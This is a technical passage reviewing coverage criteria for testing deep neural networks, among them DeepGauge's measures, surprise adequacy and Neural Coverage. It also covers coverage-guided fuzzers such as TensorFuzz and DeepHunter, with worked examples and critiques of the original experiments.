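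Top-k neuron patterns (TKNP) are uninformative in a deep network because nearly every input produces its own pattern. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 ImageNet images produced 4,999 patterns on both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, even with k = 1, so TKNP was little more than a count of the images. On the much smaller LeNet-1, 10,000 digits produced only 76 patterns with k = 1.

### Criteria modelled on MC/DC

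None of DeepGauge's criteria measures whether one neuron affects another. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) proposed four criteria that do, adapted from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed and aviation guidance recommends for the most critical software.

In ordinary software, a decision might combine three conditions, as in "((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)". MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome independently. For example, if b is 1 and c is 0, changing a from 2 to 5 changes the decision from false to true. Four well-chosen tests are enough to show this for all three conditions.

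Sun and colleagues treat a neuron in one layer as a condition and a neuron in the next layer as a decision. In their sign-sign (SS) coverage, a neuron's sign is negative if the sum entering its ReLU is below zero, and positive otherwise. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons if:

- the condition neuron changes sign between the two inputs;
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign;
- the decision neuron changes sign.

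The other three criteria replace one or both of the sign changes with a large change in value. The tester decides what counts as large. Sun and colleagues used factors of 2 and 5, which they acknowledge were experimental choices.

Full SS coverage guarantees full neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, because a neuron that changes sign must have been on for one of the two inputs. This makes SS coverage the more demanding criterion, but a test set with 60% SS coverage doesn't necessarily find more mistakes than one with 60% neuron coverage.

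SS coverage also doesn't isolate causes as well as the original MC/DC. In an example from Sun and colleagues, three neurons feed a fourth with weights of 2, −7 and 1. The first input gives the three neurons outputs of 0.4, 0 and 0, so the fourth neuron's sum is 0.8. The second input gives outputs of 0, 2 and 0, so the sum is −14. Only the first of the three neurons changes sign (the second neuron's sum was exactly zero for the first input, which counts as positive). The fourth neuron also changes sign, so the first and fourth count as a covered pair, even though the −14 comes entirely from the second neuron.

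But the second neuron caused the change. Its rise from 0 to 2 would alone have lowered the sum from 0.8 to −13.2. Switching off only the first neuron would have lowered the sum to 0, which still counts as positive. The criterion holds the other neurons' signs fixed but lets their values vary, and those values can change the result.

These criteria also take a lot of work to satisfy. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that SS coverage needs two suitable inputs for every pair of neurons in adjacent layers. One of Sun and colleagues' MNIST networks has hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons and ten output neurons. That makes 23,602 pairs, excluding connections from the input pixels.

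To find a second input for a given pair, Sun and colleagues start from an existing image and fix which neurons are on and off. This makes the relevant part of the network linear, so a linear-programming solver can look for the closest image that meets the conditions. On this network, which has fewer than 400 neurons, one call to the solver took 0.49 to 0.94 seconds on a laptop. At one call per pair, processing all the pairs would take nearly five hours.

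Sun and colleagues reduced the work by considering only the ten largest incoming weights of each neuron, which would leave 3,120 pairs in this network. They report similar coverage with this shortcut. For the much larger VGG-16, they switched to a gradient-based search and tested 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of neuron groups.

SS coverage is also difficult to measure on an existing test set, because two ordinary images usually differ in the signs of many neurons at once. Ten thousand images form nearly 50 million pairs, but in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that the MNIST test set reached SS coverage of only 5.8% on LeNet-1 and 10.6% on LeNet-5. The inputs that Sun and colleagues generated reached 86.7% to 100% on their own ten networks.

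A later criterion, DeepCon, does not need pairs of inputs. As Guo and colleagues describe it, DeepCon multiplies a neuron's output by the weight of each of its connections to the next layer and counts the connections whose product exceeds a threshold.

### DeepGauge's experiment

In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) note that DeepGauge has no test generator of its own, so it uses adversarial attacks to obtain its tests. Ma and colleagues tested their criteria on three LeNets trained on MNIST, and on VGG-19 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For the LeNets, they recorded each neuron's range on the 60,000 training images and measured coverage on the 10,000 test images. They then added 10,000 adversarial images from one attack and measured coverage again on all 20,000. On ImageNet, they started with 5,000 images and added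 another 5,000. They made 322 measurements in total, using 14 settings of the criteria.

The table gives the results for JSMA on LeNet-4 and CW on VGG-19.

| Criterion | LeNet-4, original | LeNet-4, with JSMA | VGG-19, original | VGG-19, with CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMNC, k = 10,000 | 39.7% | 52.3% | 13.5% | 18.5% |
| NBC | 9.1% | 16.2% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| SNAC | 13.5% | 27.7% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| TKNC, k = 1 | 62.2% | 66.2% | 58.8% | 68.7% |
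| TKNP, k = 1 | 787 | 1,395 | 4,999 | 9,816 |

LeNet-4 has 148 neurons, so the increase in SNAC means that the JSMA images pushed 21 more of them above their training maximum. The images pushed no additional neurons below their training minimum, so the same 21 neurons account for the increases in both NBC and SNAC.

Coverage also rose in most of the other comparisons. On ResNet-50, BIM images raised NBC from 4.1% to 11.5%, an increase of 180%, not the 280% that Ma and colleagues report. They conclude that raising coverage on their criteria "could to some extent enhance the fault detection ability" of a test set, but add that higher coverage doesn't necessarily reveal new defects, either in ordinary software or in neural networks.

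### The missing control

The larger test set contained the smaller one, so its coverage couldn't have been lower. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, use the term monotonicity for the property that adding tests never lowers coverage. They consider it essential to any coverage criterion, because a new test can't undo what earlier tests exercised. A rise in coverage after adding 10,000 images is therefore weak evidence that the criterion responds to mistakes.

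A fair comparison would have added the same number of ordinary images. This was possible for ImageNet, since Ma and colleagues used only 5,000 of the 50,000 available test images. For MNIST, they could have started with half of the test set and compared adding the other half with adding adversarial versions of the first half.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of what ordinary images would have done to KMNC. This criterion depends largely on the number of tests per section, so reducing k from 10,000 to 1,000 should have much the same effect as using ten times as many images. On LeNet-4, that reduction raises KMNC from 39.7% to 70.4%. If coverage rises by the same amount each time the test set doubles, one doubling adds about 9 percentage points. On that assumption, 20,000 ordinary images would reach about 49%. The same calculation for all five networks gives:

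| Network | KMNC on original images | Estimate for twice as many ordinary images | Measured with adversarial images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 37.3% | 45.5% | 46.6–51.5% |
| LeNet-4 | 39.7% | 48.9% | 49.7–52.3% |
| LeNet-5 | 37.2% | 46.6% | 46.0–48.8% |
| VGG-19 | 13.5% | 19.1% | 18.5–19.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 28.9% | 29.3–29.6% |

The estimates could be off by several points, because coverage may not rise evenly. Still, they suggest that most of the increase in KMNC came from doubling the number of images, and that the attacks contributed almost nothing on VGG-19 and ResNet-50.

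If the MNIST training and test images come from the same distribution, each of the 70,000 images is equally likely to produce a given neuron's highest output. The chance that a test image produces it is 10,000 in 70,000, so the SNAC expected by chance is 14.3%. Ma and colleagues measured similar values on the original test images, 13.5% for LeNet-4 and 14.9% for LeNet-5.

With 20,000 ordinary test images, the expected SNAC would be 20,000 in 80,000, or 25%. Adding FGSM, BIM or CW images instead gave between 13.5% and 20.2% on these two networks. Only JSMA approached or exceeded 25%, with 27.7% on LeNet-4 and 23.5% on LeNet-5. Ordinary digits would probably have raised SNAC more than three of the four attacks did, plausibly because each adversarial image closely resembles one already in the test set, whereas a new digit is different throughout.

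The chance baseline doesn't fit every network. SNAC on the original images was 38.5% for LeNet-1. For the two ImageNet networks, it was more than ten times what chance would predict, so something other than chance must be pushing outputs beyond the recorded ranges in those networks.

The CW results are a problem for NBC and SNAC even without a control. Adding 5,000 images designed to fool VGG-19 raised NBC by only 0.1 percentage points, so a tester relying on NBC would have had almost no sign that the new images were different. Ma and colleagues suggest that CW makes smaller changes, which disturb the network's neurons less. Yet the same images raised TKNC from 58.8% to 68.7%, more than either of the other attacks did on that network. FGSM raised NBC to 8.7% but TKNC only to 61.5%. The choice of criterion therefore affects which attack appears to test the network most thoroughly.

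Later researchers used better controls. Usman and colleagues kept the test set at 1,000 images and replaced up to 10% of them with adversarial ones, and coverage still rose under KMNC, NBC, SNAC and TKNC. Test set size therefore can't explain the rise, but the criteria may respond to any unusual image, whether or not the network gets it wrong. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), co-written by DeepGauge's lead author, Lei Ma, compared erroneous inputs with merely noisy ones on language models and found that coverage differed by only 0.32%.

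## Coverage measured against the training data

DeepGauge's boundary criteria record whether a neuron's output has left its training range, but not how far. An output just above the recorded maximum counts the same as one ten times higher. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed scoring each input by how much the network's response differs from its responses to the training data. They argue that a network is more likely to go wrong on unfamiliar inputs, so a good test set should range from familiar inputs to very surprising ones.

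### Two measures of surprise

The method starts from the activation trace α(x), the list of outputs from a chosen set of neurons for an input x. For the dim picture that the two-pixel classifier gets wrong, the trace of the three hidden neurons is (0.05, 0, 0). A tester records the traces of all the training inputs and compares each new trace with them. For a classifier, the comparison uses the predicted class, because an image might look normal for the training data as a whole but very unusual for a seven.

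Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) uses kernel density estimation. This technique places a small bell-shaped bump on each training trace and averages the bumps, so the result is high where training traces are crowded together. With T for the training inputs of the predicted class and K for the bump:

f(x) = (1/|T|) · Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)), summed over all xᵢ ∈ T

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

For a single neuron with training outputs of 1 and 2, and a bump with a standard deviation of 1 centred on each, a new output of 1.5 has a density of 0.352 and an LSA of 1.04, and an output of 5 has a density of 0.0023 and an LSA of 6.08. Kim, Feldt and Yoo found the calculation infeasible for all neurons at once, so they used one layer at a time and left out neurons whose outputs barely vary.

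Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) needs only distances between traces. Let xₐ be the training input closest to x among those with the same predicted class. Let x_b be the training input closest to xₐ among those with any other predicted class. Then:

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(xₐ)‖ / ‖α(xₐ) − α(x_b)‖

The denominator scales the first distance relative to the gap between classes, so DSA doesn't suit networks without classes, such as those that predict a steering angle.

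Suppose the two-pixel classifier had just three training pictures:

| Training picture | Trace | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.2 | (0.7, 0, 0.1) | left |
| a = 0.2, b = 0.9 | (0, 0.7, 0.1) | right |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.7 | (0.1, 0, 0.5) | both |

The classifier labels the dim picture "left", so xₐ is the first training picture, at a distance of 0.658. The nearest picture to xₐ from another class is the third, at a distance of 0.721, so the DSA is 0.658/0.721 = 0.91. A more typical left-lit picture, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.1, has the trace (0.7, 0, 0) and a DSA of 0.14. Surprise adequacy therefore singles out the failing picture, which KMNC, NBC and SNAC missed.

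But a picture with a = 0.05 and b = 0 also has the trace (0.05, 0, 0) and a DSA of 0.91, even though "left" is correct for it, because its left pixel is barely lit and its right pixel is dark. If this picture had been in the training set, the dim picture would have had a DSA of 0. Surprise cannot reveal a mistake that happens because the network responds to a new input exactly as it does to a familiar one.

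### From surprise to coverage

To score a whole test set, Kim, Feldt and Yoo choose an upper bound U and divide the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test:

SC(X) = (number of buckets i with U·(i − 1)/n < SA(x) ≤ U·i/n for at least one x ∈ X) / n

Here SA is either LSA or DSA. The upper bound is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. It also excludes irrelevant inputs, such as a traffic sign shown to an animal classifier.

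Coverage depends heavily on the upper bound U and the number of buckets n. For example, four tests might have DSAs of 0.14, 0.44, 0.91 and 2.5. With U = 2 and four buckets, the first two tests share a bucket and the last lies beyond the bound, so coverage is 50%. Raising U to 3 brings the last test within the bound and increases coverage to 75%. With U = 2 and twenty buckets, coverage is 15%.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo used 1,000 buckets throughout and set the upper bounds by hand. For LSA, the bounds were 2,000 on MNIST, 100 on CIFAR-10, and 150 and 5 on two driving networks. Coverage percentages therefore can't be compared between networks. Each test fills at most one bucket, so full coverage would take at least 1,000 tests.

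Bucket size can change which test set scores higher. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2023) compares test sets made by adding noise to 100 CIFAR-10 images. On ResNet-50, with LSA buckets of width 1, a set of 100,000 noisy copies filled 628 buckets that the training data had not, and a set of 10,000 filled 423. With buckets of width 10, the larger set filled 69 and the smaller set 83. The 10,000 real test images filled the fewest at both widths, 196 and 44.

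### The original experiments

Kim, Feldt and Yoo tested the method on an MNIST network with 99.31% accuracy, a CIFAR-10 network with 82.27% accuracy, and the two driving networks. On the ordinary test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy fell as they included more surprising images. This evidence is useful because it concerns natural mistakes and doesn't depend on an attack.

They also used surprise to detect adversarial images. For each attack, they trained a simple classifier on the surprise scores of 1,000 original and 1,000 adversarial images, then tested it on 9,000 of each. They report the AUC, which is the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial image above a random original one, so guessing gives 50%. With DSA computed over all neurons, the AUC was 97–99% on MNIST and 72–93% on CIFAR-10.

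The results depended heavily on the layer. On MNIST, LSA detected CW images with an AUC above 99% in each of the three earlier layers tested. In the last hidden layer, the AUC was 37.96%, because the adversarial images there were less surprising than ordinary digits. Kim, Feldt and Yoo still used this layer to measure likelihood-based coverage on MNIST.

In the coverage experiment, Kim, Feldt and Yoo began with the 10,000 MNIST test images and added 1,000 images from each of five attacks in turn. Likelihood-based coverage rose from 29.5% to 62.0% and distance-based coverage from 46.0% to 72.3%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. As in DeepGauge's experiment, they did not compare these increases with the effect of adding the same number of ordinary images. They mainly wanted to check that surprise coverage rises along with the DeepGauge criteria, which supports surprise coverage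 only to the extent that those criteria are reliable.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo claim that choosing images for retraining by surprise improved accuracy on adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. To test this, they took the lowest quarter of the surprise range, the lowest half, the lowest three quarters and the full range. They drew 100 adversarial images at random from each, trained the network for five more epochs, and measured its accuracy on all the adversarial images. The table gives the accuracies for FGSM, averaged over 20 runs.

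| Source of the 100 images | MNIST, DSA | MNIST, LSA | CIFAR-10, DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 11.65% | 11.65% | 6.13% |
| Lowest quarter of the range | 15.60% | 25.81% | 14.86% |
| Lowest half | 19.67% | 28.45% | 14.64% |
| Lowest three quarters | 26.37% | 29.66% | 13.81% |
| Full range | 27.69% | 23.70% | 13.12% |

The 77.5% is the relative increase from 15.60% to 27.69% in the first column, a gain of 12 percentage points. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 28.69%, but only 27.69% produces a 77.5% increase.) The retrained network still got 72% of the adversarial images wrong. The baseline is a network retrained on images from the lowest quarter of the range, not the original network.

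This baseline makes the result much less impressive. Drawing at random from the full range is almost the same as ignoring surprise, since it excludes only images above the upper bound. The experiment therefore shows that retraining only on unsurprising images can be harmful, but not that selecting by surprise is better than selecting at random.

Widening the range reduced accuracy only in some cases. The full range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons, but on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and DSA, accuracy fell each time the range widened.

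### The 2021 review and refinement

By January 2021, the surprise adequacy paper had 105 citations on Google Scholar. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) checked them and found 15 papers that used the method in experiments. Several of these used it as a baseline for ranking or selecting inputs, although Kim, Feldt and Yoo had proposed it as an adequacy criterion.

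Its main practical problem was speed. DSA compares every test trace with every training trace, so doubling both sets quadruples the work. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the program without changing what it calculates. This cut the time to compute DSA for 10,000 MNIST images on a desktop computer from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds. LSA became 60% faster on a laptop but no faster on the desktop.

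They also tried comparing tests with only part of the training data, selected in one of three ways:

- at random;
- by keeping the least surprising training inputs of each class, to avoid noise and outliers;
- by dropping inputs whose traces nearly duplicate another's.

Using a randomly selected third of the training data lowered DSA's AUC on adversarial images by less than 1%. The more elaborate selection methods did no better than random selection, which is also the easiest. LSA needed about half the data to perform nearly as well as it did with the full training set.

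Weiss and colleagues trained the same MNIST architecture 100 times to check the original detection results. They used FGSM images and digits with more realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast.

| Altered images | Mean AUC, DSA | Mean AUC, LSA |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 0.971 | 0.924 |
| Corrupted | 0.835 | 0.779 |

This confirms that surprise can detect altered images, at least on MNIST, but detection was clearly worse for the realistic corruptions. The AUC also ignores whether the network classified each image correctly, so it does not measure how well surprise detects mistakes. For LSA on adversarial images, the AUC ranged from 0.882 to 0.963 across 100 networks that differed only in the randomness of training. Weiss and colleagues therefore recommend averaging LSA over several trained networks, which is of limited help to a tester who has to assess one particular network.

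### Neural Coverage

Yuan and colleagues object that most earlier criteria treat each neuron as a separate unit and sort continuous outputs into "covered" and "not covered". They proposed eight requirements for a better criterion. It should:

1. describe neuron outputs as continuous values;
2. take account of correlations between neurons;
3. describe how the outputs of a layer are distributed;
4. respond to how densely those outputs cluster;
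5. be able to use information from the training data;
6. run as matrix arithmetic, which graphics processors do quickly;
7. be cheap to update when new tests arrive;
8. have no settings for the user to choose.

They credit only their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), with meeting all eight requirements. None of the eight requires that the score be related to mistakes, or that it never fall when tests are added.

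NLC measures how widely a layer's outputs spread. For each neuron, it uses the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For each pair of neurons i and j, it uses the covariance cᵢⱼ, which is positive if their outputs tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. A layer with m neurons therefore has an m × m covariance matrix, and NLC averages the absolute values of its entries:

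NLC(layer) = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cᵢⱼ|

The network's score is the sum over its layers.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and tests A and B give the outputs (0, 0) and (4, 2). The variances are 4 and 1, and the covariance is 2, so the score is (4 + 1 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2.25. Test C, with outputs (4, 0), is the first in which only the first neuron is active. Adding it reduces the variances to 3.56 and 0.89, the covariance to 0.89, and the score to 1.56. Adding test D, with outputs (0, 2), completes the four combinations of active and inactive neurons and lowers the score to 1.25.

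The score falls partly because NLC is higher when neurons' outputs are correlated. Across tests A and B, the two neurons' outputs rise together. The four tests spread over a rectangle and cover more of the layer's possible behaviour, but the covariance between the two neurons is zero.

Variance can also fall without any change in correlation. NLC combines n₁ earlier tests with a batch of n₂ new ones as follows, where Σ is a covariance matrix, μ is a list of mean outputs and ᵀ turns a column into a row:

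Σ = (n₁Σ₁ + n₂Σ₂)/(n₁ + n₂) + n₁n₂(μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ/(n₁ + n₂)²

A single new test has no spread, so Σ₂ is zero and the first term shrinks. For one neuron with standard deviation σ and n earlier tests, the variance falls whenever the new output is closer to the mean than σ·√((n + 1)/n), which is about one standard deviation. If the outputs follow a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of new tests from the same source will lower the variance.

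Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they update the score only when it rises. Otherwise, they discard the new tests and restore the previous values. They suggest that once the score stops rising, the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour.

The calculation is fairly fast. Processing 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on ResNet-50 took 4.4 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage and 432.5 seconds for distance-based surprise coverage. But the matrix's memory use grows with the square of a layer's width, and a layer of 1,000 neurons needs a million entries.

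### What NLC's developers reported

To compare criteria, Yuan and colleagues built test sets that they believed they could rank in advance. They ranked the real test images as the most diverse, followed by a set of noisy copies ten times as large, and then a noisy set the same size as the real one. The table shows how much each set raised coverage on ResNet-50 beyond what the CIFAR-10 training data had reached.

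| Criterion | 10,000 real images | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 2.15 points | 4.54 points | 2.52 points |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 8.52 points | 28.37 points | 26.96 points |
| Surprise coverage (DSA), bucket width 0.1 | 146 buckets | 426 buckets | 307 buckets |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Only NLC gave the expected order here, for all three image networks on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and for a text classifier. The other criteria gave noise higher scores, which counts against using them to compare test sets of this kind.

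The large gaps in NLC's scores probably come from its update rule. The formula alone gives little reason to expect them, because 100 images drawn at random have, on average, nearly the same variance as the 10,000 they come from. But once the training data has been processed, only unusual batches can raise the score, and 10,000 different photographs contain more of these than noisy copies of 100 photographs do.

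To see how coverage responds to inputs that cause mistakes, Yuan and colleagues compared the test images with adversarial versions of the training images. They made these with CW and projected gradient descent (PGD), which, like BIM, works in small steps. On ResNet-50, NLC rose by 1.0 for the test images, 2.4 for the CW images and 22.9 for the PGD images.

The researchers then applied the same kinds of change to 1,000 test images without altering the network's answers. NLC rose by only 0.13 to 0.20, less than for the full test set, as they had predicted. NBC and SNAC both failed this check. With CW changes, both metrics rose more for these images than for the full test set, and with PGD changes, neither rose.

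NLC also worked well as a guide for fuzzing. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 failed on 8,716 of the 10,000 images produced by NLC-guided fuzzing, compared with 4,730 of 10,000 produced by random mutation.

### Should adding or reordering tests change the score?

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues published a critical review of NLC in January 2026. Two of them, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had developed surprise adequacy, a competing method, but their central objection is easy to check by hand.

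They consider monotonicity essential to a coverage criterion, but plain NLC is not monotonic. In their example, two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, with a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the new tests might be valuable boundary cases.

Updating the score only when it rises prevents these falls, but makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the four tests from the earlier example run in the order A, B, C, D, the score reaches 2.25 after two tests, and the rule discards C and D. If they run in the order A, C, B, D, the rule discards only D, and the final score is 1.56.

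To see whether this matters in practice, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled each test set 20 times. The lowest score was 0.8–4.2% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and 7.5–10.4% below it on ImageNet, depending on the network. This variation is probably too small to overturn the comparisons in the table above, where NLC differed by a factor of two or more. But it could easily hide the effect of adding a few hundred tests, which is what a tester would usually want to measure.

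Ren and colleagues found the same problems in language models. When they added adversarial texts to ordinary ones, plain NLC fell in all 13 of their comparisons. The version that updates only on increases rose in nine and fell in the other four, presumably because the tests came in a different order. Neither version rose significantly more for texts that the model got wrong than for texts with harmless noise.

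NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't set a target or tell how much remains untested. Yuan and colleagues argue that a maximum can mislead. At a threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training data alone bring neuron coverage on ResNet-50 to 100%, so neuron coverage can't guide further testing. They advise developers to raise NLC as far as they can. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues reply that developers still wouldn't know when to stop.

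Surprise coverage avoids all three problems, because a filled bucket stays filled, the order doesn't matter and the maximum is 100%. But it requires the settings that NLC was designed to eliminate. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues think a continuous criterion could also be monotonic, perhaps by measuring the volume that the outputs occupy, but they don't provide one.

### Reducing a network to one number

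The review also questions how NLC uses the covariance matrix. Two layers can have quite different patterns of correlation and still get the same score, because NLC only adds up the entries. Each covariance also appears twice in the matrix, so it has twice the weight of a variance.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues instead recommend the determinant, which measures the volume of the outputs' spread. It would treat the two-neuron example more sensibly, giving 0 for tests A and B, which lie on a line, and 4 for all four tests. They acknowledge that it takes longer to compute and wouldn't solve the problems of monotonicity, order or the lack of a maximum.

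The determinant has a more serious drawback for large networks. It is zero if even one neuron never changes its output, or if there are no more tests than neurons in the layer. Any set of 4,000 tests would therefore score zero on a layer with 4,096 neurons.

Another problem is that NLC adds up the layers, and the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every case that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined. Users don't have to choose a layer, as they do with surprise adequacy, but the total in effect measures the last one. The researchers suggest reporting each layer separately, although one test set may then score higher than another on some layers and lower on others, leaving no overall ranking.

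### Can anyone rank test sets in advance?

NLC's good results depend on rankings that Yuan and colleagues assumed. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues argue that those rankings come from confusing coverage with diversity and with the ability to reveal mistakes. A set of only adversarial images may reveal many mistakes but leave most ordinary behaviour untested, so it need not have higher coverage than an ordinary test set.

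They offer two counterexamples. For the first, they used DeepCrime, a tool that imitates developers' mistakes, to create 101 faulty versions (mutants) of a CIFAR-10 network. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them. A set with adversarial changes that left the network's answers intact exposed 46, although Yuan and colleagues had ranked such a set lower. The difference is only two mutants, and the comparison seems to have used altered versions of the whole test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues had altered just a tenth of it. Still, the result shows that images can be useful tests even when the original network classifies them correctly.

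For the second counterexample, the noisy copies, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues compared histograms of neuron outputs, using a measure that is zero when two histograms are identical. Noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images differed from the full test set by 0.00006, whereas copies of 100 similar images differed by 0.011. By this measure, the copies of random images preserve nearly all of the test set's variety. But an average histogram can fail to show rare inputs, which may be the ones a tester most needs, so it is still plausible that 10,000 different photographs make a better test set than noisy copies of 100.

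The review proposes comparisons that don't depend on such judgements. One is to build a series of test sets, each containing the previous one, and measure how strongly a criterion responds as the sets grow. Another is to check whether sets with higher coverage expose more real or deliberately inserted faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also accept evidence that a criterion helps a generator find failing inputs, and they describe NLC's fuzzing experiment as properly designed.

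## Generating tests by mutation and search

Researchers have built many coverage-guided generators since 2018, and most report finding large numbers of failing inputs. Those numbers are evidence for coverage guidance only if the same generator finds fewer failures without it. Yuan and colleagues' fuzzing experiment is one of the few that compare a coverage-guided generator with random mutation.

### The fuzzing loop

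The survey by Guo and colleagues describes coverage-guided generation as a loop that runs until coverage reaches a target or the computing budget runs out. A typical round has five steps:

1. Choose a seed from a queue, which at first contains only existing inputs.
2. Mutate the seed, for instance by adding noise or rotating it slightly.
3. Run the network on the mutant and record its answer and its neuron outputs.
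4. Check for a failure. Most tools use a metamorphic relation, which requires the mutant to get the same class as the original input. If it doesn't, save it as a failing input.
5. If the mutant passes, add it to the queue if it raised coverage. Otherwise discard it.

The two-pixel classifier shows how this can find a fault. It correctly labels a seed with a = 0.68 and b = 0.64 as "both". The coverage criterion is KMNC, with each hidden neuron's range of 0 to 1 divided into ten sections. Suppose each mutation happens to darken both pixels by 0.10.

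| | a, b | h₁, h₂, h₃ | Answer | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.68, 0.64 | 0.04, 0, 0.32 | both | Starts in the queue |
| Round 1 | 0.58, 0.54 | 0.04, 0, 0.12 | both | Reaches a new section of h₃ and joins the queue |
| Round 2 | 0.48, 0.44 | 0.04, 0, 0 | left | Fails, so the fuzzer saves it |

The fuzzer could reach the failure only through the first mutant. No change of up to 0.10 per pixel makes the classifier mislabel the original seed, so a fuzzer that mutated only the seed would have found nothing. A fuzzer guided by neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 would have discarded the first mutant, because it activates the same neurons as the seed, h₁ and h₃.

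But a fuzzer that kept every passing mutant, without measuring coverage, would have found the same failure. A fair test of coverage guidance therefore needs an unguided fuzzer that can also build on its own mutants. If the unguided fuzzer always restarts from the original inputs, it lacks both coverage guidance and the ability to build on earlier mutants, so we can't tell which difference affected the result.

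### How the generators differ

DeepTest (Tian and colleagues, 2018) was an early test generator for driving networks. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) describe it as applying natural image transformations and using metamorphic relations to find errors. Their own tool, TensorFuzz, brought the loop of ordinary coverage-guided fuzzers to neural networks in general. DLFuzz (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) replaced random mutation with gradient steps on a single network, so it doesn't need a second network as DeepXplore does. DeepHunter combines DeepGauge's coverage criteria with several rules for choosing seeds. ADAPT, a later tool by Lee and colleagues, changes which neurons it targets as testing proceeds.

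| Tool | Which seed next | How it changes the input | Coverage signal | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTest | The newest | Transformations such as blurring and shearing | Neuron coverage | Steering changes too much after a harmless alteration |
| TensorFuzz | Usually the newest | Random noise, or random edits to text | Distance from all earlier activations | Any condition that the user specifies |
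| DLFuzz | Each image in turn, with its own queue | Gradient steps | Neuron coverage | The class differs from the original's |
| DeepHunter | Usually those it has mutated least | Eight image transformations | Neuron coverage or a DeepGauge criterion | The class differs from the original's |
| ADAPT | Each image in turn | Gradient steps towards selected neurons | Neuron coverage or TKNC | The class differs from the original's |

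The tools also limit how much a mutant can differ from its original, so that the original's label stays correct. TensorFuzz can cap the total change to any pixel, and DLFuzz keeps only mutants within a small distance of the starting image. DeepHunter allows repeated changes to contrast, brightness, blur and noise, but at most one translation, scaling, shear or rotation. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports that up to 98% of the resulting images were valid.

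### TensorFuzz and its random baseline

Odena and Goodfellow rejected neuron coverage because a few images can achieve full coverage. TensorFuzz instead stores a list of activations for each input in the queue, often from just the last layer or the one before it. A mutant counts as new coverage if its activations are more than a distance L from the nearest stored list.

In the two-pixel example, the raw scores are (0.12, 0, 0.96) for the seed and (0.12, 0, 0.36) for the first mutant, so the distance between them is 0.60. The fuzzer adds the mutant to the queue if L = 0.5 but discards it if L = 1. Unlike neuron coverage, this criterion takes account of combinations of neurons, but its results depend heavily on L, and users have to find a good value by trial and error.

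TensorFuzz favours recent additions to the queue. If tₖ is the time at which input k joined, the probability of choosing it at time t is:

p(k) = e^(tₖ − t) / Σⱼ e^(tⱼ − t)

Inputs that joined at times 1, 2 and 3 are chosen with probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. The current time t cancels out of the formula, so the newest input keeps its 67% until another one joins. Odena and Goodfellow explain that a recent input is more likely to lead to new coverage and that this advantage fades with time, but their formula doesn't make it fade. An input that joined ten time units before the newest is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen. If coverage stops rising, the fuzzer will keep mutating the same few inputs.

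Odena and Goodfellow ran three experiments, each with random search as the baseline. In the first, they trained an MNIST classifier to 98% accuracy with a deliberately careless calculation of the loss, which could produce "not a number" (NaN) values. NaN errors are convenient for fuzzing because, like crashes, they can be detected without an oracle. No MNIST image triggered the error. TensorFuzz found an input that triggered it in each of ten runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each.

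The second experiment compared an MNIST classifier that used 32-bit numbers with a 16-bit copy. The two gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images. TensorFuzz could change each pixel by up to 0.4, and it found changes that made the two disagree for about 70% of the images it tried. Random search found none with the same number of mutations. The third experiment tested whether a small language model trained on Shakespeare could be made to repeat words or produce any of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, both methods made it repeat words, but TensorFuzz made it produce six of the forbidden words and random search only one.

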